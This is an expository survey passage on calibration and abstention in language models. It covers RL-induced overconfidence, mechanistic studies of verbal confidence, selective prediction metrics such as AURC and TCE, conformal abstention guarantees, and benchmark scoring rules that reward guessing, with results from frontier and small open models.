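Replacing "likely" with a fixed number such as 70% ignores that people use the word for a range of probabilities and disagree about the range. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each certainty phrase as a distribution over probabilities, fitted to a survey of how radiologists understand it. They suggest, for example, that "maybe" could have the density 6x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

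This method calculates ECE by dividing each statement among the bins according to its distribution. With five equal bins, a "maybe" counts as 0.10 of a statement in the lowest bin, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. The accuracy in a bin is the weighted share of its statements that were correct. This keeps the estimate steady as the number of bins grows, but it also counts a doctor who says only "maybe" and is right half the time as miscalibrated. Her accuracy is 50% in every bin, including those near 0 and 1, so with many narrow bins her ECE is about 0.19. The method treats the spread of "maybe" as a claim that some of her cases are much more likely than others, although the spread could just reflect disagreement about what the word means.

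The study applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT scan as the truth. The radiologists tended to be underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, though this varied widely by radiologist and disease. The method also works for language models because it needs only their words. Its corrections are changes of phrase rather than new numbers, such as replacing "likely" with "maybe" in 30% of cases.

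### What post-training changes

GPT-4's multiple-choice probabilities fitted its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning, and the training objectives suggest why. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, the more probable of two answers is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it with probability q. Pretraining minimises the logarithmic score, a proper score, so its expected value is lowest at q = 0.6. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has an expected reward of

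0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always giving the more probable answer, and its probabilities then no longer show that it is wrong 40% of the time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the related point that nothing in such a reward makes a model less confident in its errors.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that during training with this kind of reward, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

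Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the explanation to answers with many possible wordings. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers meaning "Paris" in cases where it is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of all those answers. This requires the model to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. They therefore expected base models to be calibrated when answering directly, but not necessarily when reasoning first, since the reasoning determines the answer. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, measuring confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. The results fit this expectation, since only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

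Tao and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen3 family, where post-training improved both ECE and AUROC for all three of their signals. The two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues asked the models for some reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues also found base models poorly calibrated under that condition. Base models are also bad at stating their confidence when asked. In Kim and Kang's experiment, two of the five base models gave usable replies to less than 20% of the questions. Post-training can therefore make a model's distribution over answers less informative while making its stated confidence more usable.

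The conversational format also biases a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared a model's confidence in an answer that appears as its own earlier reply with its confidence in the same answer when the user supplies it. Post-trained models were significantly more confident when the answer appeared as their own.

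Some of the damage to calibration can be repaired. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195 for a model trained on human preferences. Adjusting the temperature lowered it to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration lowered it to 0.024. When the training optimised calibration alone, the ECE fell close to zero, but the model drifted towards random guessing, with an accuracy of 25%.

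### Whether stated confidence is imitation

A language model could learn to write phrases like "I'm 90% sure" by copying people, without assessing its answer. Small models often behave as if they learned this way. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

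Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the source of its stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia questions. They focused on the line break right after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request for a confidence rating. If the model only produced a suitable phrase when asked, changing its activations at the line break should not systematically affect the rating.

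The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break after the answer raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer when it produced the rating made little difference, which suggests that it had already stored an assessment. Similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and a reasoning model, Magistral Small, also pointed to the position after the answer.

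The stored assessment contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise concludes that stated and token-based confidence each reflect only part of a richer internal state.

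These experiments are strong evidence against pure imitation, at least in the models tested, but they don't establish that the assessment is about truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models for an answer and a confidence rating, and later gave them a choice between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". On average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

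A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model shows every answer above a certain confidence, its confidence will perfectly predict which answers it shows but only imperfectly predict which are correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model showed an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Stated confidence in these models seems to combine some evidence about the answer with a separate tendency to show it.

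Token probability is a less useful benchmark for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over the reasoning rather than concentrated in the final answer. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability in four of seven comparisons.

Reading a model's activations directly may not predict correctness much better than using its outputs. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the position after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only about 0.66, roughly what Kumaran got by combining the model's token probability with two forms of stated confidence.

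## Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a rule outside the model shows the user an answer only if its confidence score, whatever the source, passes a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if the score discriminates well, also lowers selective risk.

### Chow's rule

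The best cut-off depends on the cost of withholding an answer. With the same costs as in ECUAS (1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one and c for withholding), the rule should release an answer with probability p of being right when

1 − p < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c.

Chi-Keung Chow derived this rule in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), and described the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If c is 0.2, the rule releases every answer that is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

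Many users can't set a penalty for withholding an answer. They may instead want the highest coverage with a risk of at most 10%, or the lowest risk at a coverage of 60%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as a fixed penalty does. The rule releases answers whose chance of error is below some cut-off, withholds those above it and, where necessary, releases a random fraction of those exactly at it.

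Model B, for example, was right on 57 of the 60 answers it marked 99% and on 13 of the 40 it marked 80%. For a target risk of 10%, the rule releases the first 60 answers and about 5 of the other 40, picked at random. Each of those 5 answers has a 67.5% chance of being wrong, but the system still meets its target because the target applies to the average risk across all released answers, and only 5% of the first 60 are wrong.

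Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors. With c = 0.25, the rule would release even the answers that B marked 80%, most of which are wrong. An engineer can avoid this mistake by using labelled answers to choose the cut-off instead of trusting B's confidence. Only the order of the scores then matters, so selective prediction can work even with a badly calibrated model.

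### The risk-coverage curve and its area

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that is wrong about 29% of the time. If it answers only for the half of the images it is most confident about, its selective risk falls to about 6%.

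Model B's risk is 5% up to a coverage of 60%, then climbs to 30% as the rule releases the answers marked 80%. Model A's curve is flat at an expected risk of 30%, because all its answers have the same score and a system can only choose at random which ones to withhold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, uses random rejection as its baseline.

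To summarise the curve, Geifman and colleagues take the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all cut-offs:

AURC = (1/n) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident answers) / k,

where k runs from 1 to n, the number of answers. Lower is better. Even a perfect ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one, has an area above zero, because the errors count once coverage is high enough to include them. If the overall error rate is r, the perfect ranking's area is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), or 0.050 for models A and B. The excess area (E-AURC) is the AURC minus this minimum.

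Other researchers plot the accuracy of the released answers against the share rejected. Accuracy is 1 minus risk, so the area under this rejection-accuracy curve is 1 minus the AURC, and a larger area is better. The table adds model C, which is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | Area under rejection-accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
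| A | 70% | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.700 |
| B | 70% | 0.857 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.892 |
| C | 95% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.950 |

### How the areas mislead

C has the best value for all three areas, although its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. AURC mixes accuracy with ranking, so a model can improve its score just by making fewer errors. Subtracting the perfect ranking's area should remove the effect of accuracy, but C still comes out slightly ahead of B. With so few errors, even a random order can't be far from the perfect one. Dividing the E-AURC by the value for a constant score would correct this, giving 0.23 for B and 1 for both A and C. (A buyer should still prefer C to B for most purposes. The areas are misleading only as measures of how well confidence tracks the truth.)

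AURC also gives a few confident errors great weight, because an error at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage. Among 100 answers, an error in first place adds 0.052 to the area and one in 50th place adds 0.007. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in image classification where AURC gave the better score to the system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The confident errors that caused this were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC can magnify a grader's mistakes.

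They propose dividing the number of released errors by all questions, not only the answered ones, before averaging over coverage. With accuracy a, the resulting area is

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

which is 0.150 for A and 0.075 for B. Using it in place of AURC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets.

Tied scores cause another problem, and language models produce many ties because they state only a few different percentages. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a common program that treats tied answers as if they were ordered. Three of B's 60 answers tied for highest confidence are wrong. B's AURC is about 0.20 if those three come first in the file and about 0.08 if they come last among the 60.

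Even a correctly computed area includes levels of coverage that nobody would use. Franc and colleagues show that AURC is the expected risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random. Nearly three quarters of B's area comes from coverages above 60%, where most of the added answers are wrong. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range. *When should we trust the annotation?* also reports the coverage at a target risk. At a target of 5%, B answers 60% of the questions and A answers none.

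A model can also achieve a low risk by withholding its answers to all hard questions. The model in the earlier example is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and its confidence matches those rates. On a test with equally many of each, a cut-off of 50% reduces the risk from 40% to 10% by releasing all the easy answers and none of the hard ones. But a person who asks only easy questions gets as many errors as before, and one who asks only hard questions gets no answers.

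### A good AUROC and a missed target

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence scores that rank answers well also let a system meet a strict limit on errors. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options).

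They compared three scores based on how spread out a model's output is. Semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, was usually the strongest. They also trained a correctness probe on the model's activations just before it starts to answer, and combined it with each entropy score by logistic regression. The table shows the AUROC for semantic entropy, the probe and their combination.

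| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BioASQ | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedicalQA | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 4B | BioASQ | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3 4B | MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
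| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedicalQA | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B | BioASQ | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Ministral 8B | MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, which is true for the two entropy scores that take less compute (AUROC rose in 19 of 24 cases) but not for semantic entropy (5 of 12).

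Their other measure, target calibration error (TCE), tests whether a system keeps to a stated risk. For each target α, they chose the cut-off with the highest coverage at which no more than a share α of the released answers in a calibration set were wrong. They then measured the selective risk R(α) on separate test questions. TCE is the average of

|R(α) − α|

over targets from 5% to 30%. If a system aims for 5%, 15% and 25% and ends up with 12%, 18% and 24%, its TCE over those three targets is (0.07 + 0.03 + 0.01) / 3, or 0.037. A risk below the target adds to the TCE as much as one above it. When a system releases nothing, the calculation uses the model's overall error rate as its risk, which is probably why six of the seven scores for Gemma on MedicalQA have the same TCE, 0.657. A system that withholds every answer makes no errors, but it gets the same TCE as one that releases them all.

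The entropy scores failed most clearly for Ministral on BioASQ, where none of them, used alone, could bring the risk down to 15% except at trivial coverage. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the cut-off for a strict target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Scores that included the probe reached lower risks and stayed closer to their targets.

| Score for Ministral on BioASQ | AUROC | E-AURC | TCE |
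|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Probe | 0.759 | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| Combination | 0.791 | 0.114 | 0.061 |

Semantic entropy has the best AUROC but not the best E-AURC or TCE. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict target depends only on the most confident answers. If all ten sampled answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones at that score.

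Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and 40 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones have zero entropy. If the order of the other 50 answers is random, the AUROC is 0.80, but the lowest possible risk is 10 in 50, or 20%. Suppose another score puts 25 right answers at the top and orders the rest at random. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but the model can use it to answer about 32% of the questions with a risk of 15%.

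Phillips and colleagues observed this kind of cluster in Qwen's answers to TriviaQA. Many right and wrong answers had zero entropy, but the probe gave them different scores. The evidence is stronger for the mechanism than for the size of the benefit. Each test set had about 150 questions, so a risk of 15% at 20% coverage means four or five errors. The differences in E-AURC and TCE between semantic entropy and the combination are within the margin of error. The experiments covered only small models and short answers.

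### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A cut-off that kept errors below 5% on the calibration questions may have done so partly by luck. Conformal methods add a safety margin and give a provable limit on the expected errors on new questions.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply one to language models. For each possible cut-off, they count the calibration questions to which the system would release a wrong answer. If there are k of these among n questions, they choose the lowest cut-off for which

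(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, the system may release at most 49 wrong answers. The added 1 allows for an error on the new question. The probability that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most α, however good or bad the confidence score is. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, as when all are random draws from the same source.

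This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. Model A could meet a 5% limit by answering a randomly chosen sixth of the questions, since 30% of a sixth is 5%. Each answer it gave would still have a 30% chance of being wrong.

For this reason, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, prefer to bound the accuracy of the released answers. They use Bayes' rule:

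P(right | released) = P(released | right) × P(right) / P(released).

For B at 60% coverage, this is (57/70 × 0.70) / 0.60, or 95%. Their bound uses the accuracy on the calibration questions as P(right), though that accuracy is only an estimate of it. In experiments on six datasets, 75% of the answers their method released were right on average.

The error rate among released answers is harder to control. Raising the cut-off cannot increase the number of wrong answers released, but it can increase their share. If a system releases ten answers with one error and then withholds a right one, its error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. The standard conformal theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes.

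In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which an earlier method exceeds its risk target even with perfectly random samples. Their replacement starts from a cut-off shown to be safe on separate data and relaxes it by a limited amount. On three sets of questions, it released more answers than the safe cut-off alone, but it could add few when the safety margin was small.

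These guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets and questions, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a cut-off that is too low. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, under which the selected cut-off has a selective risk below the target with a probability of, say, 95% over the choice of calibration set. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the risk at each candidate cut-off and makes the limits stricter when there are more candidates.

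Certifying a low risk takes a lot of data. To certify a risk below 5% with 95% confidence, a single cut-off needs at least 59 released answers without an error, or 104 if the engineer chooses among ten cut-offs. For a cut-off fixed in advance, B's 3 errors in 60 answers establish only that the risk is below about 12%.

### What the average leaves out

Even the stronger guarantee is an average over questions, so the error rate in one subject can still be high, as it can when ECE is low. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single cut-off with one that depends on features of the question, and reports better reliability within subgroups.

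For longer answers, some conformal methods split the text into separate claims and delete those with low scores. They guarantee that, with probability 1 − α, all the remaining claims are true. An answer with no claims left counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often left answers empty or too thin to be useful. They recommend also reporting the success rate among non-empty answers. If a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and leaves a false claim in 10 of the others, the usual success rate is 90%, but the rate among non-empty answers is 75%.

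Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee did not hold when the questions differed from the calibration set, or when the model's sources contained added misleading material. The theory predicts this, because the questions are then no longer exchangeable.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured how much a change of questions can affect the error rate, though without a conformal guarantee. They used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert Qwen3-14B's P(True) scores into probabilities, and released answers with a probability above 65%. If the probabilities were right, the risk would be at most 35%. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 40% and was wrong on 23% of those. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, it answered 21% and was wrong on 63% of those.

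A separate scorer, trained on 8,000 labelled answers, did better on both sets, but its risk still rose from 16% to 46%. Some of these errors were grading mistakes, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly, and a partial review found many valid answers marked wrong. The trained scorer's AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.787, slightly higher than the 0.779 that the original P(True) score achieved on TriviaQA, where P(True) stayed within its limit. The trained scorer could still rank the answers to the new questions, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same chance of being right.

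## Scoring abstention and stated penalties

In selective prediction, a rule outside the model decides which answers the user sees. A model can also decide this itself by replying "I don't know". An evaluator can score these decisions by assigning points to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, without extracting a confidence score. The points determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

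### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. A guess therefore never scores less than an abstention, and if it has probability p of being right, its expected score is higher by p. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses September 10. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 10,000 such questions the model would score about 27 points, while a model that abstained would score none.

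Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume a finite list of possible replies, at least one of which is right. The replies' probabilities of being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a probability above zero and therefore a higher expected score than "I don't know".

For example, OpenAI's o4-mini got more SimpleQA questions right than the newer GPT-5-mini because it guessed more often. In a run by Kalai and colleagues without special instructions, o4-mini hardly ever abstained and got 20.6% right, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and got 16.0% right. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

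Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10 for not helping the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Some current tests collect the information needed for a better scoring method but don't use it. For example, Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, with a prompt that asks for a confidence score, but its headline result counts only right answers.

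### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive exactly when p > L/(1 + L). This value is the threshold t, the probability of being correct above which answering scores better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

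An evaluator can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, answering is better when p > t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scores under the penalty version with L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues use the reward version in their prompts because they find it easier to understand.

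Suppose that models A and B, which each got 70 of 100 questions right, act on their stated confidence. A states 70% for every answer, and B states either 99% or 80%. With a penalty of L = 3, A abstains on everything, because 70% is below the threshold of 75%, and scores 0. B answers everything and scores (70 − 3 × 30)/100, or −0.20 per question. If an engineer corrects B's 99% to 95% and its 80% to 32.5%, B answers only the 60 questions it had marked 99%. It got 57 of those right, so it scores (57 − 3 × 3)/100, or 0.48. The table adds other penalties and model C, which states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time.

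| Penalty L | Threshold t | A | B | B, corrected | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

C scores highest in every row because a penalised score, like AURC, depends on knowledge as well as on good decisions about when to answer. To measure the decisions alone, an evaluator can compare each model with the better of two crude policies, answering everything and answering nothing. The corrected B beats that baseline by 0.14 at L = 1, 0.48 at L = 3 and 0.30 at L = 9, while C and A never beat it.

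The choice of scale also affects how large a difference looks. With L = 3, if abstentions earn 0.75 and errors earn 0, the scores of −0.20, 0 and 0.48 become 0.70, 0.75 and 0.87. The order is the same, but the gaps are a quarter as wide.

### Telling frontier models the rule

A model can't adjust its answers to an unstated penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt next to the question. In their wording, the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below a threshold such as 75%, and an abstention counts as 75% correct.

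They tested this in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system outputs the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. At t = 0, where the model isn't allowed to abstain, it picks the better of its two answers.

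Each cell in the table gives the score without the agreement check, then with it.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
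| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out, even though it cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of all questions to 14%. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

However, the second column shows that the check also raises scores when the evaluator subtracts errors without telling the model. At L = 1, the penalty alone reverses the incentive. At L = 0, the improvement comes partly from a different procedure, in which the model chose between two attempts instead of abstaining. Stating the rule raised all four models' scores at L = 1 even without the check. Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined about a third of the questions when the rule was unstated, got 46% right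 instead of 37% once it was stated.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that the accuracy of the answers a model gave was below the threshold. Even a model that knows very little can avoid a negative score by abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

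### Whether small models follow a stated threshold

More abstention under a stated rule doesn't establish that a model is following the rule. It might simply be reacting to the word "abstain". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for following a threshold to good effect:

- abstaining must be an available reply;
- the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct;
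- it must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with or without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On 500 short factual questions, the average abstention rates were:

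| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, even though the higher threshold required more certainty. The rates with the line had little room to rise. Four other models had more room, abstaining on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points when the threshold increased.

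Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With t fixed at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

Individual decisions provide a stricter test. If a model assigns an answer a 60% chance of being right, it should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. No fixed probability could justify withholding it at 0.5 and giving it at 0.9. Without the extra line, Moon found reversals of this kind on 1.4% to 40.1% of a checkpoint's questions, averaging 13.5%, and most of them came from OLMo 3. Random variation in the decisions could explain some reversals, and reading a different threshold might change the probability a model assigns to its answer.

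With the extra line, reversals were rare. The models' decisions were mostly consistent with believing that nearly every answer was less than 50% likely to be right. But that belief would have been badly calibrated, because 46% of the questions were worth answering at t = 0.5 according to the models' own recalibrated P(True) scores, and 71% of those answers were right.

Moon then removed the need for the models to estimate anything. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer if t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of a real one.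 Some of the models therefore seem able to compare two percentages but fail to do so when they have a specific question and answer in front of them. (Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave considerable weight to their own P(True), so the test didn't fully isolate this step.)

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more in this test, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. They met the second requirement here, but not when they had to decide about their own answers. In that case, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

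### Moving the threshold outside the model, or training it in

An engineer can apply the threshold t instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon took the answers the 12 checkpoints gave when told never to abstain, recalibrated their P(True) scores with labelled answers, and released only the answers whose recalibrated scores were above t. The results below are scored with the penalty L that corresponds to each threshold.

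| Threshold | Answered, extra line | Answered, external cut-off | Score, extra line | Score, external cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The external cut-off necessarily releases fewer answers as t rises. It scored clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it answered more questions, but the difference at t = 0.75 is too small to be reliable. A system that released every correct answer and no wrong ones would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold. The better method scored about two fifths of that at 0.5 and a tenth at 0.75.

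These results used labels from the same set of questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the cut-off to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, the cut-off released 29% of the answers at t = 0.75. It scored below constant abstention and about 0.28 points per question below the prompt with the extra line. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the cut-off was too cautious but still beat the extra line at t = 0.5. The recalibrated number no longer matches the chance of being right, which is the same failure that Terven and colleagues observed between TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

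Training gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt undid this, and the model answered 93% of the questions. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.088 at an unseen threshold of 0.75, compared with −0.054 for the original model, though Moon ran that training only once.

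### Why frontier and small models differ

The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the threshold, but most of Moon's models did not. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. When Moon gave the final versions of the four small models questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test Kalai and colleagues used, none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

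Reasoning is a more plausible explanation. All four frontier models can reason before they reply, so they could estimate their chance of being right and compare it with the threshold, whereas Moon's main models answered directly. In earlier work that Moon reviews, frontier models were better at deciding when to answer if the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Size may matter too, since in three of the model families the larger model responded more in the test with a stated probability. Neither experiment varied reasoning, size and training separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

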